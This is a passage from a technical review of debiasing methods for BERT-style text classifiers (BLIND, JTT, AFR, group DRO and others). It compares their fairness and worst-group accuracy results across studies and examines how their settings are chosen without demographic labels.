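On DeBERTa, the control reduced the TPR gap by the same amount as BLIND. BLIND was better on independence, separation and sufficiency, but the control achieved about two thirds to three quarters of BLIND's improvement on each. The remaining differences are 0.003 to 0.005, smaller than the control's standard deviations of 0.006 to 0.009. The control also had smaller precision gaps than BLIND. On BERT, the control achieved about half of BLIND's reduction in the TPR gap, without BLIND's loss of accuracy.

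The most likely explanation is chance. The TPR gap of standard DeBERTa had a standard deviation of 0.031 over only five runs, so its average of 0.270 may be a little high, which would make both BLIND and the control look better than they are. The extra weights may also have had a mild regularising effect. Either way, the DeBERTa results are not evidence that the success detector caused the smaller TPR gap.

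The paper's main table obscures this problem because its control row for DeBERTa repeats the figures that the appendix gives for BERT, including a TPR gap of 0.253. As a result, BLIND appears to be ahead of the control by 0.010. In another error, the 2022 version lists the TPR gap of BERT's control as 0.480, almost twice that of standard training, but describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable. The 0.480 is probably a summed gap entered in the wrong column, since it is close to standard training's summed gap of 0.472.

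In the 2022 version, BLIND also failed on DeBERTa when Orgad and Belinkov chose its settings by accuracy alone. The gap was 0.279, slightly worse than with standard training. They reduced it to 0.243 by choosing the settings with a group-labelled validation set. The final paper's results for BLIND on DeBERTa match those of the 0.243 model on every metric that both versions report. The final version describes a modified rule for choosing settings without demographic labels, which may have led to the same model. Still, the success of a method meant for data without demographic labels should not depend on such a small difference in how its settings are chosen.

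### Gender gaps in occupation classification

The biographies are a harder test, with 28 classes and a naturally occurring imbalance. The table gives the results for BERT. The correlation is between each occupation's TPR gap and its share of women.

| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation | Precision gaps, summed | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 3.80 | 0.34 | 1.56 |
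| Control | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 3.90 | 0.37 | 1.60 |
| JTT | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 3.43 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| BLIND | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 3.09 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| Scrubbing | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 2.77 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| BLIND and scrubbing | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 2.89 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| DFL-demog | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 2.38 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| DFL-demog and scrubbing | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

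BLIND lowered accuracy from 0.864 to 0.826 and left the TPR gap almost unchanged (0.137 compared with 0.136). The test set has equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, so the 3.8-point loss is the average of the losses for the two genders. Because the gaps between them did not narrow, the model probably became worse at recognising the occupations of both women and men.

The metrics that start from the model's prediction did improve. The average precision gap per occupation fell from 13.6 points to 11.0, and sufficiency fell from 1.559 to 1.097. If the model labels a woman and a man as surgeons, the two labels now differ less in reliability. But if surgery is a typical occupation, a female surgeon is still as far behind a male surgeon as before in her chance of being recognised as one. The lower correlation means that the gaps in recognition follow the gender make-up of occupations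 less closely, though they are no smaller on average.

Sufficiency also varied more across runs with BLIND. Its standard deviation over five runs was 0.47, about three times that of standard training and as large as the improvement in sufficiency.

JTT's results on the biographies were the reverse of those on the tweets. It had little effect on any metric, and BLIND did better on correlation, precision and sufficiency, though it lost more accuracy. With 28 classes, a model makes many mistakes unrelated to gender, such as confusing similar occupations, and JTT copies all the misclassified examples. This may explain its weak results, but Orgad and Belinkov did not examine its error sets.

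With DeBERTa, BLIND reduced the TPR gap from 0.134 to 0.123, but the change was not statistically significant. It significantly reduced the correlation, from 0.819 to 0.638, and sufficiency, from 1.597 to 0.906, while accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.835. The control had a TPR gap of 0.129, a correlation of 0.795 and a sufficiency of 1.403. With both language models, the control's results on this task were much closer to those of standard training than BLIND's were. The occupation results are therefore better evidence than the sentiment results that the success detector itself has an effect.

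These results are also the basis for calling BLIND competitive with methods that use demographic labels. With both BERT and DeBERTa, BLIND had a lower correlation and a better sufficiency score than INLP and RLACE. But INLP lost less accuracy (1.1 points with BERT and 1.2 with DeBERTa, compared with 3.8 and 2.9 for BLIND), and its TPR gap was no larger than BLIND's with either model.

Of the rival methods, scrubbing most challenges the case for BLIND. It reduced BERT's TPR gap to 0.123 and sufficiency to 0.901 with almost no loss of accuracy, and like BLIND it needs no demographic labels on individual biographies. Listing the words to delete is easy for English pronouns but much harder for dialect, which affects spelling, grammar and vocabulary. Orgad and Belinkov used scrubbing only on the biographies.

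Adding BLIND to scrubbing did not help much. The combination was less accurate than scrubbing alone, with larger precision gaps and worse scores for separation and sufficiency. Only the correlations improved, and only slightly. DFL-demog, in contrast, improved on every fairness metric in the table when combined with scrubbing. BLIND may have been correcting mostly for pronouns and names, in which case its weights would mainly reduce accuracy once scrubbing had removed them.

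### The accuracy paid for a smaller gap

Dividing the reduction in the gap by the loss of accuracy gives a rough price. On sentiment with BERT, each point of accuracy bought

- about 1.5 points of TPR gap with BLIND
- about 3 points with INLP or RLACE
- about 4 points with FairBatch
- about 6 points with JTT
- about 8 points with DFL-demog

Per 1,000 tweets, BLIND made 18 more mistakes than standard training, JTT made 12 more and DFL-demog made 17 more. A stronger setting did not improve BLIND's trade-off between gap and accuracy. The model in the 2022 version had a smaller gap, 0.221, but an accuracy of only 0.742, so the gap narrowed by about 1.2 points for each point of accuracy lost.

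The ratio is unreliable when accuracy barely changes. On DeBERTa, JTT appears to narrow the gap by 17 points for each point of accuracy lost, but only because its accuracy fell by half a point, which is within the variation between runs. On the biographies with BERT, BLIND lost 3.8 points of accuracy and did not narrow the TPR gap.

These accuracy losses were measured on a balanced test set. Giving up the shortcut would lower accuracy more if new tweets had the same 70/30 skew as the training data. Assuming that the model is more accurate on the more common dialect in each mood, the rates calculated for BERT imply a loss of about 2.5 points for BLIND instead of 1.8, and 2.9 for JTT instead of 1.2. A developer who tests only on data with the original skew would see this larger loss and none of the benefit.

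Treating lost accuracy as a trade-off for lower bias raises another problem. Orgad and Belinkov found that accuracy and bias tended to fall together as γ increased, and took this as a reason to use accuracy as a guide when choosing settings. But BLIND could be reducing bias either by correcting a shortcut or by producing a weaker classifier. They did not compare it with an ordinary classifier of the same accuracy, such as one trained for less time. If such a classifier had similar precision gaps and sufficiency, the occupation results would be little evidence for BLIND. This objection applies less to JTT's sentiment results, because performance on the worse-served tweets improved even as overall accuracy slipped.

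### Reruns by other researchers

Independent evidence on BLIND is scarce. *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* (2024) reran BLIND and JTT on the same two tasks, but it shares an author, Belinkov, with the BLIND paper. Two 2025 studies from other groups applied BLIND to new tasks.

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods for debiasing classifiers that recognise emotions in speech. They trained on recordings from podcasts (MSP-Podcast) and from actors (CREMA-D), and skewed the data so that one gender outnumbered the other 20 to 1 in each emotion. Men were in the majority for some emotions and women for others, so gender became a shortcut for predicting emotion, much as dialect became a shortcut in the tweets. They used WavLM and XLSR, two models already trained on large amounts of speech, as encoders.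 The table shows the root-mean-square TPR gap between women and men.

| Encoder and dataset | Standard training | BLIND | Learning from Failure | Weighting by gender labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, MSP-Podcast | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| WavLM, CREMA-D | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| XLSR, MSP-Podcast | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| XLSR, CREMA-D | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that BLIND is almost identical to standard training. That is true for the podcasts but slightly understates BLIND's effect on the acted speech, where the gap shrank by 4 or 5 points. In the better of the two acted-speech cases, however, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged over the emotions, fell from 0.68 to 0.62. Giving more weight to the rarer gender closed far more of the gap in all four cases, but it requires gender labels.

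This was not a close replication. Lin and colleagues kept the encoders frozen, so BLIND could change only the small classifier on top, whereas Orgad and Belinkov fine-tuned the whole model. Lin and colleagues also used a single mild setting, γ = 0.7, below the lowest value that Orgad and Belinkov tried. Their printed formula has the same flaw as the one in *FairLangProc*, because it sets the weight from the predicted success alone. The formula for the version with gender labels is more seriously flawed. Taken literally, it gives less weight to one gender, however easy or hard that gender is to detect. That version did very badly on the acted speech, widening the gap from 0.25 to 0.52 with XLSR.

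Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested their implementation of BLIND on BERT with GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. The average score fell from 77.4 with standard training to 76.3 with BLIND, but the second average leaves out one task for which BLIND has no result. On the tasks they share, standard training averages 76.2, nearly the same as BLIND, but only because of WNLI, where standard BERT scored 38.0% and BLIND 56.3%. When WNLI is also excluded, BLIND's average is about two points lower than standard training's.

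To measure bias, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model's representations link male words with mathematics and female words with the arts. The average association fell from 0.244 to 0.073, although on film-review sentiment it rose from 0.149 to 0.238. The test uses single words and does not measure whether the classifier makes more mistakes for women than for men. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say it needs more random seeds and a wider search of settings.

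*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found no gain from JTT over standard training on CivilComments when models were selected by overall accuracy alone.

### The reach of two English tasks

The tweets are a clean test of whether a method can counteract a known shortcut, but the test is relatively easy because many tweets contradict the shortcut. These make up 30% of the training data, or about 19,500 examples, compared with 5% in Waterbirds, and each dialect accounts for half of all tweets. Speakers of a minority dialect may be rarer in real data, which would leave methods that learn from mistakes with far fewer examples to learn from.

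The group labels, an estimated dialect and a binary gender, are also coarse. Orgad and Belinkov note that demographic labels often miss non-binary people and people who face several kinds of bias at once, such as Black women. This is one reason they want a method that needs no labels. Their experiments do not measure results for either group.

They also suggest that BLIND may close less of the measured gaps than DFL-demog because it also acts on other, unidentified biases. The biographies could provide a partial test, since some reveal the subject's age, nationality or religion. If BLIND narrowed gaps between those groups too, its poor trade-off on gender would be easier to defend.

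## Benchmark tests on the worst-served group

Most tests of JTT on text use CivilComments and MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues reported the following results in 2021, using a group-labelled validation set to choose every method's settings.

| Method | Group labels in training | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 92.6% | 57.4% | 82.4% | 67.9% |
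| CVaR DRO | No | 92.5% | 60.5% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 92.5% | 58.8% | 80.8% | 70.2% |
| JTT | No | 91.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.9% | 69.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 11.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.5. The tradeoff was much worse on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy rose 4.7 points and average accuracy fell 3.8. Out of 100,000 MultiNLI sentence pairs, about 1,000 would be neutral pairs with a negation word, the group on which standard training did worst. If this is still the worst group, JTT would get about 47 more of these pairs right but make about 3,800 more mistakes overall. Group DRO would get about 98 more right but make about 1,000 more mistakes overall.

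### How JTT closes 75% of the gap

The best-known claim about JTT is that it closes 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO without group labels on the training data. To get this figure, divide JTT's gain in worst-group accuracy by group DRO's gain on each dataset, then average the results:

- MultiNLI: 4.7 / 9.8 = 48%
- CivilComments: 11.9 / 12.5 = 95%
- Waterbirds: 14.1 / 18.8 = 75%
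- CelebA: 33.9 / 41.7 = 81%

Two of the four datasets contain images, and the results on the two text datasets differ widely. The 95% for CivilComments also makes JTT look better than it is, because group DRO wasn't trained on the groups used to score it. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four broad ones (toxic or non-toxic comments, with or without any mention of an identity) and tested it on the 16 narrower ones.

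### Class balancing as a rival explanation

JTT's error set for CivilComments consists almost entirely of toxic comments, so including six copies of each mistake raises the toxic share of the training data from 11% to about 43%. Simply balancing the classes raises it to 50% and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, matches the performance of group DRO on this dataset.

Idrissi and colleagues tested how much such balancing helps. They balanced the classes either by discarding examples from the larger classes (subsampling) or by drawing examples from the smaller classes more often (reweighting). They also balanced the groups by both methods, which requires group labels. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. They again used a validation set with group labels to choose which model to keep.

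| Method | Group labels in training | CivilComments, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| JTT | No | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| Class reweighting | No | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Class subsampling | No | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% | 78.0% |

On CivilComments, JTT and class reweighting differ by only 0.3 points, as one would expect if JTT mainly balances the classes. Class reweighting is also faster, with a median of 39 minutes per epoch across the four datasets, compared with 74 for JTT.

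MultiNLI is a better test of whether JTT does more than balance classes, because its three classes are already almost equal in size. JTT did no better than standard training in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments on this dataset. Their standard model scored about the same as Liu and colleagues' did, but their JTT model scored 5 points lower. One possible reason is that Idrissi and colleagues trained their text models with AdamW, whereas Liu and colleagues had found it helpful to train JTT's first model with plain stochastic gradient descent. JTT also has six settings to tune, compared with four for class balancing, so 50 random combinations cover its options less thoroughly.

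Balancing MultiNLI's classes by subsampling removes only 309 of the 206,175 training pairs, so it should be practically the same as standard training, but it scored 2.7 points lower. Differences of two or three points on MultiNLI may therefore be due only to chance, including luck in the search.

Group DRO was the only method with a clear lead on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude a fix for a shortcut that affects only a small part of the data. For example, subsampling to six equal groups leaves about 9,100 pairs, or 4% of the original set. Group DRO instead keeps all the data and adjusts each group's weight based on its current loss.

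The largest changes from the 2021 results were on the image datasets. With more tuning, standard training's accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 47.2% to 79.7% on CelebA and from 72.6% to 85.5% on Waterbirds. JTT's average lead over standard training across the four datasets shrank from 16.2 points to 0.6.

### Larger comparisons and later reruns

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, ran a much broader comparison, training more than 10,000 models to test 20 methods on 12 datasets. They tried 16 random settings for each method and reran the best one three times. In their main comparison, no group labels were available even for choosing settings, so they kept the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. These conditions are harder than those JTT was designed for, but closer to the situation of a developer who has no demographic labels.

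*UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, tests both BERT and RoBERTa, a later language model, on MultiNLI. The table compares worst-group accuracy in all four studies.

| Study | CivilComments, standard | CivilComments, JTT | MultiNLI, standard | MultiNLI, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 57.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 61.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 67.5% |
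| Yang and colleagues | 63.2% | 51.0% | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| *UNMASK*, BERT | – | – | 62.1% | 62.5% |
| *UNMASK*, RoBERTa | – | – | 71.3% | 70.1% |

None of the three later studies reproduced JTT's gain on MultiNLI. The *UNMASK* figures are the least precise, because the hardest group in that test has only 87 sentence pairs. A single pair changes the score by more than a percentage point, and sampling error alone is about 5 points. The other two studies used much larger test sets and found no gain either.

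In *Change is Hard*, JTT scored 12 points below standard training on CivilComments. Yang and colleagues used a smaller version of the dataset, with 148,304 training comments instead of 269,038, so their scores can be meaningfully compared only with each other. Learning from Failure did even worse than JTT, at 42.2%. The best methods adjusted only for class size. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size reached 68.6%, and standard training followed by retraining the output layer on class-balanced data reached 67.8%.

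No method beat standard training on MultiNLI by more than 0.4 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the type of imbalance. They found that current methods help when classes are unequal or when a shortcut is strongly correlated with the label, but rarely help when an attribute is merely uncommon, as negation words are in MultiNLI.

The benchmark tests did not include BLIND, but they did include plain focal loss, from which BLIND takes its weighting formula. Focal loss scored 61.9% on CivilComments and 62.4% on MultiNLI, below standard training on both. Down-weighting easy examples is therefore not enough to help the worst group, and any benefit from BLIND on these datasets would have to come from its success detector.

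Yang and colleagues also found that, on several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, a drawback that average accuracy may not show. For a toxicity filter, this could mean that the model catches more abuse aimed at a group, but a larger share of the comments it flags are harmless.

### When class balancing fails

Class balancing can also fail when training runs long. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on CivilComments without early stopping, until it nearly fit the training data. When they balanced the classes by drawing toxic comments more often, worst-group accuracy improved at first but then collapsed, ending no better than without balancing. Multiplying the loss on toxic comments instead had the same result.

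The researchers attribute the collapse to overfitting. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one, so a model trained on balanced classes sees each toxic comment almost eight times as often as each non-toxic one and may memorise it. JTT's six copies of each mistake carry a similar risk. Idrissi and colleagues avoided the collapse through extensive tuning with group labels, which developers may not have.

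LaBonte and colleagues' remedy combines the two kinds of balancing. They discarded non-toxic comments at random until these outnumbered toxic ones by three to one, then corrected the remaining imbalance by drawing toxic comments more often. The resulting model reached 77.6% accuracy on the worst-served group in an easier version of CivilComments that has four groups instead of 16. Choosing the ratio by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same model.

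According to the 2024 paper, class reweighting also explains why worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell during training in LaBonte and colleagues' 2023 experiments. Whether JTT's assumption about early mistakes holds therefore depends partly on how developers balance the classes.

### Retraining only the last layer

Later methods keep JTT's idea of learning from mistakes but change much less of the model. They build on deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a model in the standard way, freezes the encoder and retrains the output layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. DFR works if the encoder has learned the reliable features and the output layer relies too much on the shortcut. DFR needs group labels for the held-out data, which the later methods try to do without.

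Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, split the training data in two. Their method, AFR, trains a standard model on 80% of the data and retrains the output layer on the other 20%, giving each example a weight proportional to

β · exp(−γ · p)

Here p is the probability that the first model gave the right class, γ sets how strongly mistakes count, and β is one divided by the number of examples in the class. At γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 has about 25 times the weight of one from the same class with p = 0.9. At γ = 0, the weights only balance the classes. A penalty keeps the new output layer close to the old one.

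The first model is not trained on the held-out 20%, so it still makes informative mistakes there after full training. AFR, unlike JTT, therefore does not depend on stopping the first model's training at the right moment. AFR added an average of 6% to standard training time, compared with 205% for JTT.

On MultiNLI, AFR reached 73.4% accuracy on the worst group and 81.4% on average. Its worst-group accuracy was slightly higher than JTT's original score, and it lost only 1 point of average accuracy, compared with 3.8 for JTT. On CivilComments, AFR did slightly worse than JTT on both measures, with 68.7% for the worst group and 89.8% on average. Qiu and colleagues used group labels to choose AFR's settings.

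They also tested the limits of this approach by training a neural network on CelebA to find weights that would balance the groups, using only the first model's predictions and the class labels. The network could not find such weights. With true group-balanced weights, worst-group accuracy reached 86%, compared with AFR's 82%. This suggests that a model's mistakes can't fully replace group labels, whatever method is used to turn them into weights.

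### Mistakes, disagreements and random examples

The held-out mistakes that LaBonte and colleagues inspected in 2023 came from their work on selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). They compared several ways of choosing the held-out examples and balanced the classes in each case. The table shows worst-group accuracy, using the four-group version of CivilComments.

| Examples used to adjust the output layer | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
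|---|---|---|
| None (class-balanced training only) | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Random | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Worst mistakes of the fully trained model | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Worst mistakes of an early-stopped model | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Largest disagreements between the two models | 79.1% | 70.7% |

On MultiNLI, the early-stopped model's mistakes were the most useful examples, about 8 points better than random ones. This is the best evidence from outside Liu and colleagues' research group that early mistakes can help reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut when the classes are balanced. But on CivilComments, random examples did better than mistakes by about 15 points or more.

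LaBonte and colleagues suggest that disagreements work better there because they identify the examples the model is most uncertain about rather than the hardest ones. Finding disagreements also does not require task labels, so developers can label only the selected examples, in some cases as few as 20.

The rise from 61.4% to 80.5% with random examples was puzzling because the held-out data were as unbalanced between groups as the training data. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues called a similar result a "free lunch" and left it unexplained. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues found a more ordinary explanation in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025).

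Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer improved results significantly only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. The apparent benefit of retraining on CivilComments arose largely because class reweighting had damaged the original model, which left a lot of room for improvement. On MultiNLI, where the classes are equal in size, standard training beat every version of plain last-layer retraining. They conclude that AFR also works mainly by balancing groups indirectly through its weights.

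### Evidential Alignment

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, use uncertainty as well as mistakes. Their output layer produces an amount of evidence for each class, which is zero or more. With K classes, the uncertainty about an example is

u = K / (total evidence + K)

A second stage retrains the output layer on held-out data, drawing equally from each class. Examples that the first stage classified correctly have a weight of 1, and those it misclassified have a weight of u. With no evidence, u is 1, and it falls as evidence accumulates.

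Ye and colleagues describe this as up-weighting mistakes, but u never exceeds 1, so the printed formula gives mistakes less weight than correct predictions. For example, if a two-class model has 8 units of evidence for the wrong class and none for the right one, u is 2/10, and this confident mistake counts one fifth as much as a correct prediction. If the code follows the printed formula, the method's gains cannot come from emphasising mistakes as JTT does.

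The reported results are nevertheless strong. Evidential Alignment reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.5% on MultiNLI and 80.2% on CivilComments, with average accuracies of 80.6% and 87.1%. It used no group labels, even for choosing settings. The MultiNLI result is surprising because Hill and colleagues found that retraining the output layer usually lowers worst-group accuracy on that dataset. An independent rerun would be worthwhile.

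### Current scores

Recent comparison tables often copy older scores. For JTT on MultiNLI, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still lists the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues reported, while LaBonte and colleagues' 2023 table uses the 67.5% from Idrissi and colleagues.

CivilComments scores are even harder to compare because the dataset has two versions, one with 16 groups and one with four. The four-group version merges all identities, so better results for some can make up for worse results for others. This adds more than 10 points to the same method's score. Group DRO, for example, scores 69.9% with 16 groups and 80.4% with four.

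Ye and colleagues' table puts both kinds of score in one column, which makes their method appear about 11 points better than JTT on CivilComments. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) avoids this by reporting the four-group version as a separate experiment. The next table also separates the two kinds of score. It lists Evidential Alignment with the four-group results because its score is in their range.

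| Method | Use of group labels | MultiNLI | CivilComments, 16 groups | CivilComments, 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Choosing settings | 72.6% | 69.3% | – |
| AFR | Choosing settings | 73.4% | 68.7% | – |
| SELF with disagreements | Choosing settings | 70.7% | – | 79.1% |
| Class reweighting, stopped early | Choosing settings | 68.0% | – | 78.9% |
| Discarding and reweighting (3:1) | None | – | – | 77.6% |
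| Evidential Alignment | None | 74.5% | – | 80.2% |
| DFR | Retraining and choosing settings | 70.8–74.7% | 70.1% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 77.7% | 69.9% | 80.4% |

On the four-group version of CivilComments, Evidential Alignment is only 1.3 points ahead of class reweighting with early stopping. Its average accuracy is 87.1%, slightly below the 88.6% that a program would get by labelling every test comment non-toxic, though that program would miss every toxic comment. On MultiNLI, where class balancing cannot help, group DRO still leads the methods in the table by about 3 points.

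A better language model may matter as much as the choice of debiasing method. In *UNMASK*, switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised the worst-group accuracy of standard training on MultiNLI by 9 points, almost twice the gain that Liu and colleagues reported for JTT. The best methods in that test reached 73.9% with BERT and 77.0% with RoBERTa. But the size of the improvement is uncertain because the test group is small. Yang and colleagues also compared five language models and found that BERT was competitive with the others.

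## Choosing settings and checking results without demographic labels

Developers can train JTT without demographic labels, but they still have to decide when to stop training the first model and how many copies to make of each example it misclassifies. Researchers usually make these choices using a validation set with group labels. They tune many related methods the same way. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* notes that all the methods it compares rely on group labels for choosing the final model, including those that ignore them during training.

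### What JTT loses without group labels

Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by choosing settings once by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once by average accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
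|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, JTT lost 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and half of it on CelebA. All three methods did worse than standard training, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The comparison is slightly unfair to the three methods, because Liu and colleagues used group labels to tune standard training.

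Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing settings because small groups, such as the blond men in CelebA, barely affect it. Tuning for it typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large parameters. Both make it easier for a model to memorise its training examples, and a model that has memorised the copied mistakes may learn little from them that applies to new examples.

With λ = 1, JTT is the same as standard training, so in theory a good search that includes this value should never do much worse than standard training. But for text, the search covered only λ = 4, 5 and 6, with the first model trained for one or two epochs. Adding λ = 1 would let developers turn the method off, though they would still need a way to tell when it was doing harm.

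The full results of *Change is Hard* provide similar evidence for text. Yang and colleagues also tried an oracle that picked the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set itself. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy with that from their main comparison, which selected models by worst-class accuracy. It covers methods that do not use group labels in training.

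| Method | CivilComments, oracle | CivilComments, no group labels | MultiNLI, oracle | MultiNLI, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 63.2% | 66.8% | 66.4% |
| JTT | 64.3% | 51.0% | 69.1% | 65.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 51.0% | 42.2% | 63.6% | 57.3% |
| CVaR DRO | 68.7% | 62.9% | 63.0% | 48.2% |
| Focal loss | 62.0% | 61.9% | 69.4% | 62.4% |

Standard training needs little tuning, so its score fell by at most half a point without group labels. JTT's score fell by 13 points on CivilComments and 4 on MultiNLI. JTT scored slightly higher than standard training on both datasets with the oracle, and lower on both without it. The oracle has an unrealistic advantage because it uses the test results, so a real group-labelled validation set would probably give results in between.

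The results also depend heavily on luck. In a separate comparison of language models in the same paper, JTT with BERT reached 69.6% on CivilComments without group labels, almost 19 points more than in the main experiment. With RoBERTa, JTT scored 58.0% without group labels and 66.7% with them, while standard training scored 61.0% without them and 63.1% with them. A developer whose search happened to produce a bad model would have no group labels to detect the problem with.

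### How large the labelled set has to be

JTT's labelled validation set can be small, at least for images. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with only part of each set:

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds images | Worst-group accuracy | CelebA images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,199 | 86.7% | 19,867 | 81.1% |
| One fifth | about 240 | 84.0% | about 4,000 | 81.1% |
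| One tenth | 119 | 86.9% | about 2,000 | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | about 60 | 76.0% | 993 | 82.2% |

The paper's caption places the drop at one twentieth of the validation set on CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds. Even with that drop, tuning with about 60 group-labelled images gave a much better result (76.0%) than tuning for average accuracy on all 1,199 (62.5%).

The results for the smallest sets must depend heavily on which images they include. If waterbirds are as common in the validation set as in the training data, 60 images would include about 14 waterbirds, seven of them on land. Getting one of those seven right instead of wrong would raise the group's measured accuracy by 14 points. If a model's true accuracy on any group is 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 9 points with 25 examples, 5 points with 100 and 2 points with 400.

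*ShakyPrepend* (2026), a study of learning for many groups at once, found that tuning for the worst group helped that group when there was plenty of validation data. With little data, the estimate of worst-group loss was so noisy that tuning for overall loss was often more reliable. Tuning for overall loss may not work as well for JTT, because JTT did badly when tuned for average accuracy.

Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test on text, where the standard validation sets are much larger. MultiNLI's contains 82,462 sentence pairs, 40% as many as the training set. Since the worst group makes up about 1% of the training data, a random sample of 1,000 pairs might include only ten from that group. Negation words can be found automatically with a word list, but human raters have to judge which identities a comment refers to. Raters would have less to label if they checked only likely examples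 of a rare group found by a search, but this would miss examples that the search was not designed to find.

### BLIND's rule for choosing settings

Orgad and Belinkov designed BLIND so that developers could choose its settings without demographic labels. They tried 20 combinations of γ and the temperature t. They choose the highest γ and the lowest t that keep accuracy above 95% of the best accuracy on the task with the same language model, because they reason that these settings debias most aggressively.

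In effect, the rule limits the loss of accuracy and picks the available setting that comes closest to that limit without exceeding it. Standard training with BERT classified 86.4% of the biographies correctly, which would put the threshold, 95% of that figure, at about 82.1%. BLIND scored just above that, at 82.6%. The match is only approximate because these are test figures and the rule uses validation data. Still, much of BLIND's 3.8-point loss on this task seems to be due to the choice of 95%. A higher threshold would have reduced the loss and probably weakened the debiasing.

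The rule never measures bias. Even if a classifier had no harmful shortcut, the rule would still select the most aggressive setting that passed the accuracy test. It therefore limits how much accuracy is lost by using BLIND but doesn't guarantee that BLIND makes the classifier fairer.

The rule is also ambiguous, because the highest γ may pass the test only at a high temperature. To see why this matters, take two examples for which the success detector gives success the same odds of o to 1 before the temperature is applied. The main model gets the first right, as predicted, and the second wrong. The second example's weight is then larger by a factor of

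o^(γ/t)

At odds of 9 to 1, this factor is 81 for both γ = 2, t = 1 and γ = 16, t = 8, but about 43 million for γ = 8, t = 1. A developer who always prefers the highest γ could therefore choose a setting that distinguishes much less sharply between expected and unexpected outcomes than one with a lower γ. Ranking the settings by γ/t would avoid this.

The experiments also used demographic labels indirectly. Orgad and Belinkov derived the rule from plots of how accuracy and bias changed with γ and t, and calculating bias required the labels. They also used the labels to balance the validation set. On a validation set with the same skew as the training data, a model that stopped using a shortcut would lose more accuracy, so the 95% limit would rule out more of the aggressive settings.

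For developers who can measure fairness, Orgad and Belinkov describe another criterion, the distance to optimum:

distance = √((best accuracy − accuracy)² + bias²)

Bias here is the average of several fairness metrics, and a smaller distance is better. The criterion is sensitive to the scales of bias and accuracy. On the biographies, the absolute values of standard BERT's metrics average about 1, while accuracy can only range from 0 to 1. At that level, reducing bias from 1.00 to 0.99 would make up for a loss of 14 points of accuracy. Orgad and Belinkov advise adapting the definition to the application's needs, which should include putting bias and accuracy on comparable scales.

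### Selection by class accuracy

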